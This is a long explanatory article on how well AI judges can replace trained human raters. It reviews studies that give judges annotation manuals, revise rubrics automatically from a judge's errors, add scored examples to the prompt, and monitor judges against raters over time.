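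None of these studies compared untrained raters, trained raters and a judge on the same adjudicated items. Davis had teachers score before and after training but did not test an AI judge. Calderon and colleagues compared judges with human raters but did not compare the raters before and after training. Chen and colleagues had figures for raters before and after training and also used GPT-4 as a judge, but they showed it the correct answer to each question, so it did not need the raters' knowledge.

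These studies therefore give good evidence that training can improve human ratings, and some evidence that judges can stand in for particular groups of raters, but they do not show what share of the trained raters' gain a judge has. A company that still trains raters could find out for its own task, at little extra cost, by giving its qualifying test to the judge and to some of its new raters on their first day, before anyone has corrected them.

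## Giving the judge the whole manual

The simplest way to pass on what raters know is to put their whole manual in the judge's prompt. The manual leaves out rulings that nobody wrote down, but many judges aren't given the written ones either, so including the full text might close much of the gap between judges and raters. One of the most detailed tests comes from corpus annotation, where both people and language models have marked disease names in medical abstracts.

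### A test on disease names

In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) used the NCBI Disease Corpus, 793 abstracts in which raters marked 6,892 mentions of diseases. Each mention belongs to one of four categories. A specific disease is a single condition, such as Wilson's disease, and a disease class is a family of conditions, such as cancer. A composite mention covers several diseases in one phrase, as in "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy". A modifier is a disease name that describes another noun, as in "colorectal cancer families". The manual is short, with six rules on what to mark and six on what not to mark.

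The usual measure for this kind of task is F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold labels that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 gold labels and a model makes 80 marks, of which 60 are correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Under strict matching, a mark is correct only if it covers exactly the right words and has the right category.

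Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, with four prompts:

| What the prompt contained | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the names of the categories | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| The whole manual | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| The manual after automatic revision | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The manual after revision by a human expert | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

For the automatic revision, GPT-4o labelled five sample abstracts, analysed its errors against the gold labels and updated the manual. For the last prompt, a human expert made the changes, using the model's error report. In their discussion, Kim and colleagues credit the manual with raising F1 from 0.36 to 0.58, but their table shows that the manual alone raised it to 0.46, less than half of that gain. The rest came from revisions by GPT-4o and the expert, who had both seen the gold labels.

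The manual mostly helped GPT-4o avoid marking text that wasn't a disease name. When a mark counts as correct if it overlaps a disease name, whatever its category, adding the manual raised precision from 0.77 to 0.94 but lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.66. With the manual, nearly all of the model's marks overlapped a disease name, but it missed about a third of the names.

The corpus's original raters did much better, though they had more than a manual. In *An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations* (Islamaj Doğan and Lu, 2012), twelve raters practised on 20 abstracts and discussed the results before the team settled the rules. Two raters then reviewed each abstract independently, looked at a summary of their differences and revised their own labels. After this, their agreement on both words and category was above 80%, by a formula equivalent to F1. Seeing each other's labels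 before revising probably raised the figure.

Kim and colleagues argue that the manual is not enough for a model because people also learn from training. They label sample texts, see where they went wrong and internalise the corrections, whereas a model needs the same content written out. The paper reasons that if people need training, the manual must be deficient, and that a revised manual should capture what the training taught. A judge with fixed parameters does indeed keep nothing from one item to the next unless somebody puts it in the prompt. But a need for training doesn't always reveal a gap in the text. A new rater may read a clear rule one day and forget to apply it the next, and more text would not help her.

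Newer models make better use of this manual. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, GPT-5 had a strict F1 of 0.46 with a bare prompt and 0.73 with the manual. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, but without the manual it did only as well as GPT-4o had done with it. The manual raised GPT-5's score by 0.27, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o, although the two studies may have used different abstracts. The small model Llama3-8B did slightly worse with the manual than without it. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models may gain more.

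### "Tumor", "DM" and the vocabulary behind the corpus

GPT-4o tended to skip "tumor", "DM" and "APC", which are some of the most common disease mentions in the corpus. Kim and colleagues sorted the terms behind its errors and found that 50.9% were ambiguous abbreviations and 17.7% were spellings of "tumor". They trace many of these errors to two reference works that defined the scope of the corpus: Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers, and a catalogue of genetic disorders.

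The raters marked both "tumor" and "cancer" as diseases, and MeSH treats the two words as synonyms for the same heading, which it classes as a disease. A careful reader might still reserve "disease" for cancer and call a tumour, which is a lump, a sign of disease. Islamaj Doğan and Lu put the raters' convention in writing, listing a rule against marking very general terms such as "disease" and "syndrome", with an explicit exception for "cancer" and "tumor". If Kim and colleagues used the published manual, GPT-4o had this exception in its prompt and still skipped tumours.

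"DM" stands for dystrophia myotonica, another name for myotonic dystrophy. The more obvious abbreviation, MD, already stood for muscular dystrophy, and Kim and colleagues think GPT-4o missed "DM" because it associated the disease with MD. The meaning of "DM" is a fact about medical usage, not a missing rule about marking diseases. A model with more medical knowledge would get it right, and the meaning can often be found in the abstract, since authors usually spell out an abbreviation when they first use it. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation for the error. "DM" can also mean diabetes mellitus, but both are diseases, so the model should have marked the term either way.

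The position of the name in the sentence may matter more. GPT-4o was more likely to skip disease names used as modifiers, as in "DM mutation", although the manual has a rule and an example for these. Even when it found a modifier, it usually chose the wrong category. With the manual in its prompt, it marked the exact words of 56% of modifiers, but only 15% of all modifiers also got the right category. After the human expert revised the manual, the second figure rose to 44%. The original manual already contained the rule, so the expert must have made it easier to apply. The same revision seems to have hurt performance on composite mentions, where strict F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.07, but these are so rare that a few errors could change the score a lot.

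Whether to label "APC" as a disease depends on convention as well as fact. It stands for adenomatous polyposis coli, which is a disease in MeSH, but many readers know APC as the gene that causes it. *A tree-based corpus annotated with Cyber-Syndrome, symptoms, and acupoints* borrowed from the NCBI rules and lists one telling raters to mark disease names even if they are identical to gene names. That rule is not in the 2012 list, so GPT-4o may not have had it. Kim and colleagues, who include one of the NCBI corpus's creators, say that experts relabelling the abstracts today would probably tag such terms as genes. A judge that skips "APC" might therefore be following current practice, even though the gold labels count this as an error.

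The corpus has conventions that its published rules leave out. Islamaj Doğan and Lu admit that they never wrote explicit rules for some grey areas, such as adjectives. The label for "classical galactosemia" includes the adjective because the phrase names a particular form of the disease, but "inherited spinocerebellar ataxia" could be labeled with or without its adjective. Pairs of raters settled such cases in meetings, and Islamaj Doğan then went through the whole corpus to make the labels consistent. When a mention fit two categories, the team in practice gave priority to modifiers, then composites, then classes, then specific diseases. "Breast and ovarian cancer" in the phrase "breast and ovarian cancer families" is therefore a modifier, not a composite. A model couldn't work out this order from medical knowledge alone, but one sentence in the prompt would probably teach it.

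So "tumor" and "DM" are poor evidence that the manual lacked a rule. The adjectives and the order of priority are better evidence, but the error analysis covers them much less.

### Definitions and label names

A judge that skips "tumor" despite a written exception may be applying a general definition of disease instead of the manual's. The same can happen with any familiar word. For example, one research project on political events counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while another excludes them. A judge that relies on a general definition of protest will misclassify these rallies for one of the projects, even with that project's manual in its prompt.

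In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) designed tests for this in content analysis, using three political science manuals on American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Most of the tests used the Pakistan manual and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, which are far weaker than current judges. The results are therefore better evidence of how a judge can fail than of how often current judges do.

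In the easiest test, the researchers copied a definition word for word from the manual and asked the model for its label. Both models did well, so they could find a definition in the prompt. The researchers then kept the definitions but replaced informative names such as "riot" with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1". Both models did worse, although a model that worked from the definitions would have done equally well. They also did worse when the researchers shuffled the names so that each appeared with another category's definition.

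In another test, the researchers added a note to the manual saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They made the rule absurd so that a model could not have learned it anywhere else. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. It passes only if it answers correctly in all four combinations, with and without each addition, which makes it hard to pass by luck. Both models did poorly.

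Ordinary errors followed the same pattern. Mistral-7B labelled a manifesto sentence in favour of education spending as support for welfare, although the manual excludes education from that category. It labelled an article as a rally because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. In one comparison, its score rose after the researchers deleted the definitions and left only the label names.

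The layout of a manual also affected the results. Halterman and Keith rewrote each one in a uniform format, with a short definition, clarifications and sometimes examples for every label. On the American protests, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.51 to 0.65. The new format made almost no difference on the manifestos, which had the longest manual (3,910 words) and 142 categories, and F1 stayed around 0.2 or below for both models. The manual's length may be part of the reason, but choosing among 142 categories would be hard even with a short manual.

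Stronger judges may rely less on label names but may still rely on their own preferences. In the 2026 experiment, for example, most of a judge's verdicts on health conversations stayed the same after researchers reversed the scoring criterion.

### Two recent studies with the rules in the prompt

Even a judge that generally follows its manual can apply a rule unevenly. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) had two raters and an AI judge decide whether 1,000 job postings asked for collaboration and communication skills. One rule counted a single mention of mentoring as evidence of communication only if the posting elaborated on it or gave other signs. The judge had this rule in its prompt and usually followed it, but in a minority of postings it accepted a bare mention of mentoring.

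Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.98 among the raters, and between 0.70 and 0.81 between the judge and the raters. The raters had agreed on the categories before they started, so they may have shared an understanding of "elaborated" that was not in the prompt. The judges were also modest open models, one for each skill. The raters made mistakes too. One overlooked "mentoring" and "coaching others" in a posting for an engineering manager, and changed the label after the judge flagged them. Corrections like this will have raised the judge's final agreement a little.

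In the second study, the judge appears to do as well as a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, used the same manual as the human experts. One question was whether the chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. On this question, the judge's kappa with one expert was 0.52, and that expert's kappa with another was 0.54.

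The similar kappas don't mean that the judge made the same mistakes as the experts. When both experts chose the same label for a response, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% on the study's other questions. If the judge had only shared the experts' uncertainty, it should have done better on the cases they found clear.

However, that figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The experts both labelled 100 responses and agreed on 69, so the judge matched their shared label on about 31. Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the two disagreed, its total would be only about 62 of the 100. Over the full sample of 320, it matched the same expert on 70.9%. The 100 responses may have been unusually hard for the judge, or there may be a mistake in the calculation.

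Most of the difficulty was in judging degree. Suppose a chatbot recommends index funds, the user objects, and the chatbot replies that they don't suit everybody but are still its recommendation. One expert might label the claim maintained and another softened. When Alnasser and colleagues distinguished only between keeping the claim and giving it up, both kappas rose to 0.67, and the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. The experts had labelled in a single round, apparently without first agreeing on where softening begins, so their kappa of 0.54 is a low standard for a judge meant to replace trained raters.

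### Three causes of failure

When a judge with the whole manual still disagrees with trained raters, the manual may lack the rule that decides the case. The judge may also have missed the rule among all the others, or read it differently from the raters. A few extra runs can distinguish these causes when an overall score can't.

Suppose the household-repair company gives its judge the whole manual, and the judge still gets 45 of 100 edge cases wrong. The company should first check the gold labels. When Halterman and Keith examined 50 protest articles by hand, they judged that five had the wrong gold label.

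If the labels prove correct, someone who never attended the training searches the manual for a rule that settles each case. Suppose they find no rule for 20 of the cases, including the referral to a gas engineer. The company then adds the team lead's ruling on each to the prompt. If the judge erred only because the rules were missing, it should now score these 20 answers correctly, along with new answers that raise the same questions. New raters given only the original manual should also have scored the 20 answers wrongly. If they scored them correctly, the rulings probably follow from common sense or something else in the manual, and the judge erred for another reason.

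For the other 25 cases, the manual does contain a rule, so the company runs the judge again with that rule alone. If 15 scores become correct, the judge could apply those rules but had missed them in the full manual. Such errors should also depend on where a rule appears in the manual. All the models that Halterman and Keith tested changed some of their labels when the categories were reordered. More reasoning should reduce these errors too. With the same disease manual, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strict F1 of 0.48 when it did little reasoning and 0.63 when it did a lot. The gain probably came from better use of rules already in the manual.

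Giving the judge only one rule also hints at what to look for. The company can reduce this problem by mixing in several unrelated rules.

The last ten scores stay wrong even when the judge is given little except the relevant rule, because it interprets the rule differently from the company. It might treat every recap at the end of an answer as padding when the company wants recaps to count as useful. Such errors should be consistent, occurring on nearly every recap wherever the rule appears in the prompt, and the judge can quote the rule to justify the score. Repeating the rule won't help, but a clearer definition or a few scored examples might.

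The company also needs to rerun the original prompt. It picked these 45 cases because the judge got them wrong, and a judge whose verdicts vary a little between runs will get some of them right the next time by chance. If four scores become correct with no change to the prompt, the company should expect about that many chance corrections in its other tests. It should also rerun cases that the judge originally scored correctly, in case an added ruling causes new errors.

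None of the studies ran all of these tests, so any sorting of the judges' errors is rough. GPT-5 gained much more than GPT-4o from the same disease manual, so GPT-4o probably missed or misread many of the manual's rules. In the mentoring study, the errors look more like misses than misreadings, because the judge usually got the rule right. But "elaborated" is vague enough that the judge may have used a different threshold from the raters. In the study of disputed answers, the manual didn't specify how much a claim has to change before it counts as softened, so even the experts had to decide for themselves.

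Adding rulings to the manual fills only its gaps and makes it longer. A judge that already overlooks some rules may overlook a few more with each addition.

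## Rewriting the manual from the judge's mistakes

Developers can put an AI judge through much the same practice as a new rater, as long as somebody writes each lesson into the manual. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of this process for policies on what people may post online. Experts wrote a policy and used it to label a few examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples without seeing the answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons, looked for ambiguities in the policy and clarified it. They repeated this until they were satisfied. OpenAI said the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

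In OpenAI's version, people still did the revising. Researchers have since given that job to language models too.

### A new rule from ten documents

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* tests an automatic loop on three corpora of medical abstracts. One is the NCBI disease corpus. In the second, BC5CDR, raters marked chemicals and diseases, and in the third, BioRED, they also marked genes, species and other categories. For each corpus, the researchers used ten labelled documents to revise the manual and 100 others for the final test. They tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. Each round had five steps:

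1. The model labels the ten documents with the current manual.
2. A program compares its labels with the gold labels, groups the errors by type and picks the largest group.
3. The model compares those errors with cases it got right and explains the difference.
4. It turns the explanation into one general rule with exceptions.
5. It inserts the rule into the manual, under instructions not to disturb labels that are already correct.

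The loop stops when strict F1 on the ten documents reaches 0.9. It also stops if a revision fails to raise that score, and the researchers then discard the revision.

On the NCBI corpus, GPT-5's most common error at first was missing disease classes, which it did seven times. In a sentence about a family with microcephaly, short stature and other features, the raters had marked each feature as a disease class, but GPT-5 marked none of them. Short stature hardly fits the manual's definition of a disease class, so a new rater might well have made the same mistake.

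GPT-5's explanation was that conditions in a list of features look like mere symptoms. It proposed a rule that each phrase naming a clinical condition in such a list, for example after "patients with" or "characterized by", should count as a disease class. The rule excluded conditions that only modify another noun, such as "gene", and general terms and processes, such as "symptoms" and "carcinogenesis".

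After this revision, errors of this type fell from seven to one. Five errors in which GPT-5 had labelled specific diseases as modifiers also disappeared. But in a sentence about Wilson's disease, GPT-5 now marked "copper accumulation", which it had correctly left unmarked before. The exception for processes might have prevented this if GPT-5 had classified an accumulation as a process. The repair company's rule about referrals to professionals went wrong in a similar way.

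The table shows strict F1 on the 100 test documents.

| Corpus and model | Bare prompt | Original manual | Revised manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI, Gemini | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR, Gemini | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
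| BioRED, Gemini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED, DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement came from the original manual. Revising it usually added between 0.01 and 0.03. The exception was GPT-5 on BioRED, where revision added about 0.05, more than the original manual had. That gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's gains were barely statistically significant on all three corpora, and the remaining five gains were not significant. With nine comparisons, a few p-values just under the usual threshold are weak evidence, although it helps that all nine changes were improvements.

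Small gains also need checking against a judge's own inconsistency. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that running the same rubric a second time changed 5.5% of the labels on 200 answers, and that rewording the rubric changed about as many.

Two rounds of the loop with GPT-5 on BioRED cost only about $4 and took 28 minutes. A person may still revise better, as a human expert did in the earlier test of the same disease manual with GPT-4o.

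### Revising without human labels

Revising a manual without gold labels would be even cheaper. If several judges disagree about a clause, its wording is probably unclear, and clearer wording might help them all. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied every clause to some practice items. The editor then used the disputed items and the judges' reasons to rewrite the clauses that caused the most disagreement. For some clauses, the procedure also attached examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. The study used human labels only in the final test.

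Almost any edit that adds examples might make judges more consistent. To control for this, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those it had not selected. If agreement rose only after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, the choice of clauses must have mattered.

On the SummEval summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' alpha with one another from 0.577 to 0.646, while the random edits left it nearly unchanged at 0.572. But the judges' agreement with the experts who had rated the summaries did not measurably improve. Han and Kim measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. It changed by −0.007, with a margin of error from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small improvement is still possible. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher after the random edits than after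 the targeted ones (0.516 against 0.494), though this could be chance.

On HealthBench and on USR, a set of rated chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test items.

The example of the repair company's two offices helps explain the SummEval result. Suppose five judges are divided over whether a closing recap is padding. An editor that sees only their arguments could write "A recap is padding" or "A recap is not padding", and either sentence would make the judges agree. If Dublin is right that recaps are useful, the first sentence would make all five judges wrong. Their disagreement shows that the rule needs clarifying, but only somebody who knows the standard can say how.

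Han and Kim similarly suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to settle them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) divides the work this way for a codebook on what tutors say to students. Six models label the tutors' remarks, and their disagreements help direct the experts to the entries that need their attention.

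### Using raters' reasons

A human label can be correct even when the rater's reasoning is wrong. The repair company's new rater first gave the tap answer a 4 for the wrong reason. If the official score was also 4, a loop that checks only for wrong scores would miss the error.

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix revises a judge's rubric when the judge is wrong, and also when it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The judges check the short texts that tell viewers why Netflix recommended a title, for instance because it resembles a holiday romance they have seen. Human raters had labelled about 900 of these texts and written a reason whenever they failed one. When the judge and the rater both failed a text, a second model compared their reasons. Cases where the reasons differed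 went, with the judge's wrong verdicts, to the model that revised the rubric. Trained raters checked 300 of these comparisons and agreed with the second model on 98.6%.

Kong and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical loop that used only the labels, running both eight times on each of three criteria. On one criterion, the original rubric was already close to the best possible, and the loops did equally well. On another, the loop with reasons caught more bad texts but also rejected more good ones. On the third, the loop with reasons improved the rubric, but every revision based on labels alone made the judge worse, so the team was left with practically the original rubric from that loop.

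Netflix keeps its criteria confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reasons conveyed unwritten conventions or just made ordinary rules clearer. But the result is consistent with rater training, where notes beside anchor papers explain their scores.

Most gold sets don't include written reasons for their labels. ANT-OR, a system from *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, tries to infer those reasons from the labels. When a model gets an item wrong, the system finds two similar items that the model got right and asks what distinguishes them. The answer becomes a candidate rule. The system merges similar rules and keeps only those that come up repeatedly.

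One task was to sort payments by type. The first prompt had the model classify a payment by industry if the merchant's name contained an industry keyword. A later version added a rule that payments with a generic merchant name, such as "group" or "company", and a vague description belonged under "Other". The last version combined the two rules and gave industry keywords priority over the nature of the transaction.

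The researchers optimised their prompts on 200 items for each of seven tasks and tested them on 1,000 more. They counted a label as correct if at least two of five raters had chosen it. ANT-OR averaged 74.7%, 4.5 points above the best competing method, but the human raters scored 88.9% by an equivalent measure. Removing the step that extracts rules lowered accuracy on the four text tasks from 71.8% to 68.1%.

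The remaining gap of 14 points probably has little to do with missing rulings. The raters had practised on about 50 items per task, and the researchers had collected their questions, given everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines to match. The guidelines should therefore already have included most of what the raters learned during practice. The raters were also experienced professionals, and the models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3, were older.

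### Overfitting and faulty gold labels

A model that revises a manual can fit its small gold set too closely. ANT-OR's strongest rival beat it on the training payments, 98.5% to 96.5%, but scored lower on new payments, 90.5% to 92.6%. At the repair company, the rule "An answer that refuses to explain gas pipes and recommends an engineer scores 4" would fit the gold set perfectly but help with hardly any other answers. To prevent this, the medical loop required general wording instead of rules about particular words.

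A small gold set also leaves out some conventions. If a convention matters in one document in twenty, the chance that it appears in none of ten documents is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Revising the manual against those ten documents would then never recover it. The researchers think ten may have been too few, and their stopping rule depends on the same ten documents.

Mistakes in the gold labels do more harm in an automatic loop that rewrites the manual than in an ordinary test, because the loop changes the rules to fit the mistakes. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that one corrupted label led such a loop to delete correct compliance rules.

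It is safer to sort the errors before changing the manual. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers revise a codebook only if an error recurs and they can trace it to a fixable defect in the text. They record errors that come from the model or from doubtful gold labels but don't write rules for them. They also don't use the final test results to decide what to revise.

Sometimes the label is right but the judge lacks the information needed to reach it. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) revised prompts for judges of AI-written code at Meta. A separate model, the teacher, examined each label alongside the information the judge would have, and set the case aside if it couldn't explain the label. In one trial, 13 of 85 code changes had failed hidden tests. The teacher set aside 12 of those 13 and none of the 72 that had passed. Engineers who reviewed similar cases with the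 same information also missed nearly all the failures. The judge needed more information, so a better prompt would not have helped. The same would be true if the repair company's raters could see users' photographs and its judge could not.

The teacher does not reliably correct bad labels. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some rejected code changes as accepted, the teacher kept 19 of 22 wrong labels.

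### Manuals that keep growing

A loop that adds a rule for each type of error will eventually produce a very long manual, and OpenAI has trained models specifically to apply long written policies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two that read a developer's policy and decide whether a text violates it. They follow the design of an internal model that OpenAI trained with rewards for matching experts' judgments. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger one on a set of moderation cases, and 80.4% for the model it was built from. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

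OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that these models give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens (word fragments, each about three quarters of an English word), but did better with 400 to 600 in early tests. Adding more policies to the prompt also lowered accuracy slightly. A 25-word ruling on each of the repair company's 300 recurring questions would come to 7,500 words, or about 10,000 tokens. Current models may handle that much text better than these fairly small ones from 2025.

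Shahidi and colleagues cap the manual's length, and ANT-OR shortens it by merging overlapping rules. For large codebooks, *When F1 Is Not Enough* gives the model only the entries that seem relevant to the item. If the search misses the deciding rule, the judge does no better than it did before the rule was written.

New rules can also make a judge too strict, because many of them are reasons to mark an answer down. Shahidi and colleagues therefore require every new reason to fail a code change to come with a reason to pass one.

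Writing the initial rules is still hard. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduces ready-made policies for such models, OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

### When the standard or the model changes

A revised prompt can go out of date quickly. Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated a judge after the coding agent it assessed had changed. They measured its agreement with the eventual decision to accept or abandon each code change, using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. Agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, and the gain on recent changes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.74. Still, each prompt seems to have suited the work of its own period. A company that revises its manual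 from recent errors should keep the old version in case it needs to score older material or undo the change.

Netflix checks its judges every week while it runs its experiments. At least three raters label about 300 new texts, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Kong and colleagues then score both the judge and the raters against that majority. The judge's score must not fall more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the judge must score at least 0.80.

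This allows for weeks when the texts are hard for everybody. But it also makes the test easier for the judge when the raters are poorly trained. If the three raters score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the judge needs only 0.65 to pass. The test therefore works only if someone keeps the raters calibrated.

The judge passed every check during the five-week experiment, so Kong and colleagues have not yet seen how well automatic retuning works in live use. If a judge failed, a person would have to approve the new rubric, and the team would keep the old one as a backup.

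The weekly reviews also found problems that the scores had missed. For example, a text might compare two stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. Some texts met every criterion and still read oddly. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines. The raters and the judges both use these guidelines, so a new ruling reaches the judges as well as the raters. If the raters' criteria drift as they see new cases, a revision can update both groups.

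Replacing the judge's model is another reason to check the manual. A rule that corrected one model's habit may be unnecessary for its successor, or may push it too far the other way. How well ANT-OR's method transfers between model families is an open question, according to its developers. The repair company could run the new model on its gold set with and without each added rule, and drop the rules that no longer help.

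### Can a judge ask for a ruling?

A rater who can't decide asks the team lead, and the answer may become a rule for everyone. An AI judge can also be allowed to refer difficult cases to a person. OpenAI's user guide advises developers to include a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review, and the company's 2023 post on moderation proposed that people concentrate on complex edge cases, which are the most useful for improving a policy.

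A judge may not notice that it needs help. If it applies the repair company's rule on refusals, it may give the gas-pipe answer a 2 without asking for help, since the rule seems to cover it. People have this problem too. The engineers in the Meta study could mark faulty code as undecidable, but they did so only 36% of the time and called it correct 54% of the time.

The company could test whether its judge refers the right cases to a person by letting it refer any of the 100 edge cases. Suppose the judge would otherwise get 45 of them wrong. The option is well worth having if the judge refers 30 of those 45 and only five of the other 55, but it is no better than picking cases at random if the judge refers the same proportion of both groups.

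The team should also review some random cases, to catch the judge's confident mistakes. In a weekly sample of 300 answers, a convention that matters in 1% of answers would come up about three times, so a pattern might take several weeks to become clear. The team lead could then make a ruling and add it to the manual. But if she can explain her score only by saying that the answer is more like one anchor example than another, she has no rule to add.

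## Adding worked examples and past decisions to the prompt

A team lead who can't explain why she gave an answer a certain score can still add the answer and its score to the judge's prompt. The judge reads this example each time it scores a new answer, but the model's parameters don't change.

Scored examples can convey things that are hard to state. A few answers that score 3 and a few that score 4 show roughly where the boundary lies, as anchor papers do for exam raters. Examples also show how strict the raters are and how much of the scale they use, which Calderon and colleagues gave as the reason examples helped in their test. Finally, they show how rules combine when, for instance, an answer has clear steps, a friendly opening and a hidden assumption.

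Some developers show the judge the same few anchors every time. Others use many-shot prompting, which fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples. A third option is retrieval, in which a program picks the past decisions most similar to each new item and adds them to the prompt as examples.

A new rater practices by committing to a score before she hears the official one. If she gives the light-bulb answer a 5 and the team lead announces a 4, she knows she has missed something and starts looking for it. Examples in a prompt don't give an AI judge quite the same practice, because they show it the answer and the 4 together. It may infer the wrong reason for the 4, and nothing in the prompt will reveal the mistake.

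A developer could imitate raters' practice by having the judge score candidate examples without seeing the official scores, then adding the ones it got wrong to the prompt. Two methods from corpus annotation come close to this. In *Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) use the gold labels to find words that a model is likely to get wrong, then ask it to look at those words again. With four models on five datasets, this worked better than earlier ways of using examples and nearly as well as fine-tuning. *Guideline Learning for In-Context Information Extraction* turns errors into rules and retrieves the relevant ones for each new text.

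### When the anchors share the wrong feature

Suppose the repair company gives its judge three anchor examples that all score 5. They explain how to reset a tripped switch, unblock a sink and change the battery in a smoke alarm. All three solve the problem with steps in the right order, and all are under 80 words because the jobs are quick. The raters gave the 5s for the steps, but the judge could just as well learn that short answers score 5. The manual seems to support this, since it takes off a point for padding. The judge then gives a 4 to a 250-word answer about replacing a toilet's fill valve, even though the job needs all 250 words. Adding ten more short anchors would only reinforce the mistake.

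Length is a realistic example, because judges and people seem to weigh it differently. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human raters on two sets of chatbot answers. All six judges scored longer answers lower than people did, after allowing for other features such as formatting and sentiment. This is only a correlation, and some earlier research had found that judges scored long answers too highly.

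The company could correct the judge by adding two versions of the dripping-tap answer to its prompt. The original tells the user to unscrew the valve before shutting off the water, and its gold label is 3. The second version swaps those two steps and changes nothing else. Raters give it a 4 rather than a 5 because it still assumes that the tap has a rubber washer. Both versions are short, so their scores contradict the rule that every short answer gets a 5. They also have the same length, tone and topic, so only the order of the steps can explain the one-point difference.

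From the pair alone, a judge could still conclude that an answer loses a point for any step out of order, even a harmless one. The adjudicator rules this out by explaining that the answer got a 3 because the mistake would soak the kitchen, and that only danger or an unsolved problem brings a score down to 2. Adding that explanation to the prompt gives the judge grounds that the two scores don't provide, both for ignoring a harmless swap and for giving a 2 to an answer that tells the user to open a socket before switching off the power.

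The pair doesn't show that a long answer can score 5, so the company should also replace one of the short anchors with a long one. It can then test the judge on new answers that are long and good or short and bad. If the judge underrates the long ones and overrates the short ones, it is still relying on length.

Choosing anchors to cover the range of scores doesn't prevent this problem. For a judge of short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) set aside a fifth of 97 human-rated stories, grouped them by their pattern of scores, used representative ones as examples, and checked the judge against human ratings of the other stories. This is a sensible way to get a variety of scores, but if the high-scoring examples all happened to have a first-person narrator, the judge could still associate first-person narration with high scores.

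### Examples, context and separate criteria

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several changes to a judge's rubric, including adding examples. They changed only the judge's rubric and took the human scores from two existing datasets. The first contained student essays, and they used the essays written for three of its questions. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and other people had scored it on separate criteria such as organisation and word choice. The second contained 50 instructions with five models' answers to each. Three experts had scored every answer from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

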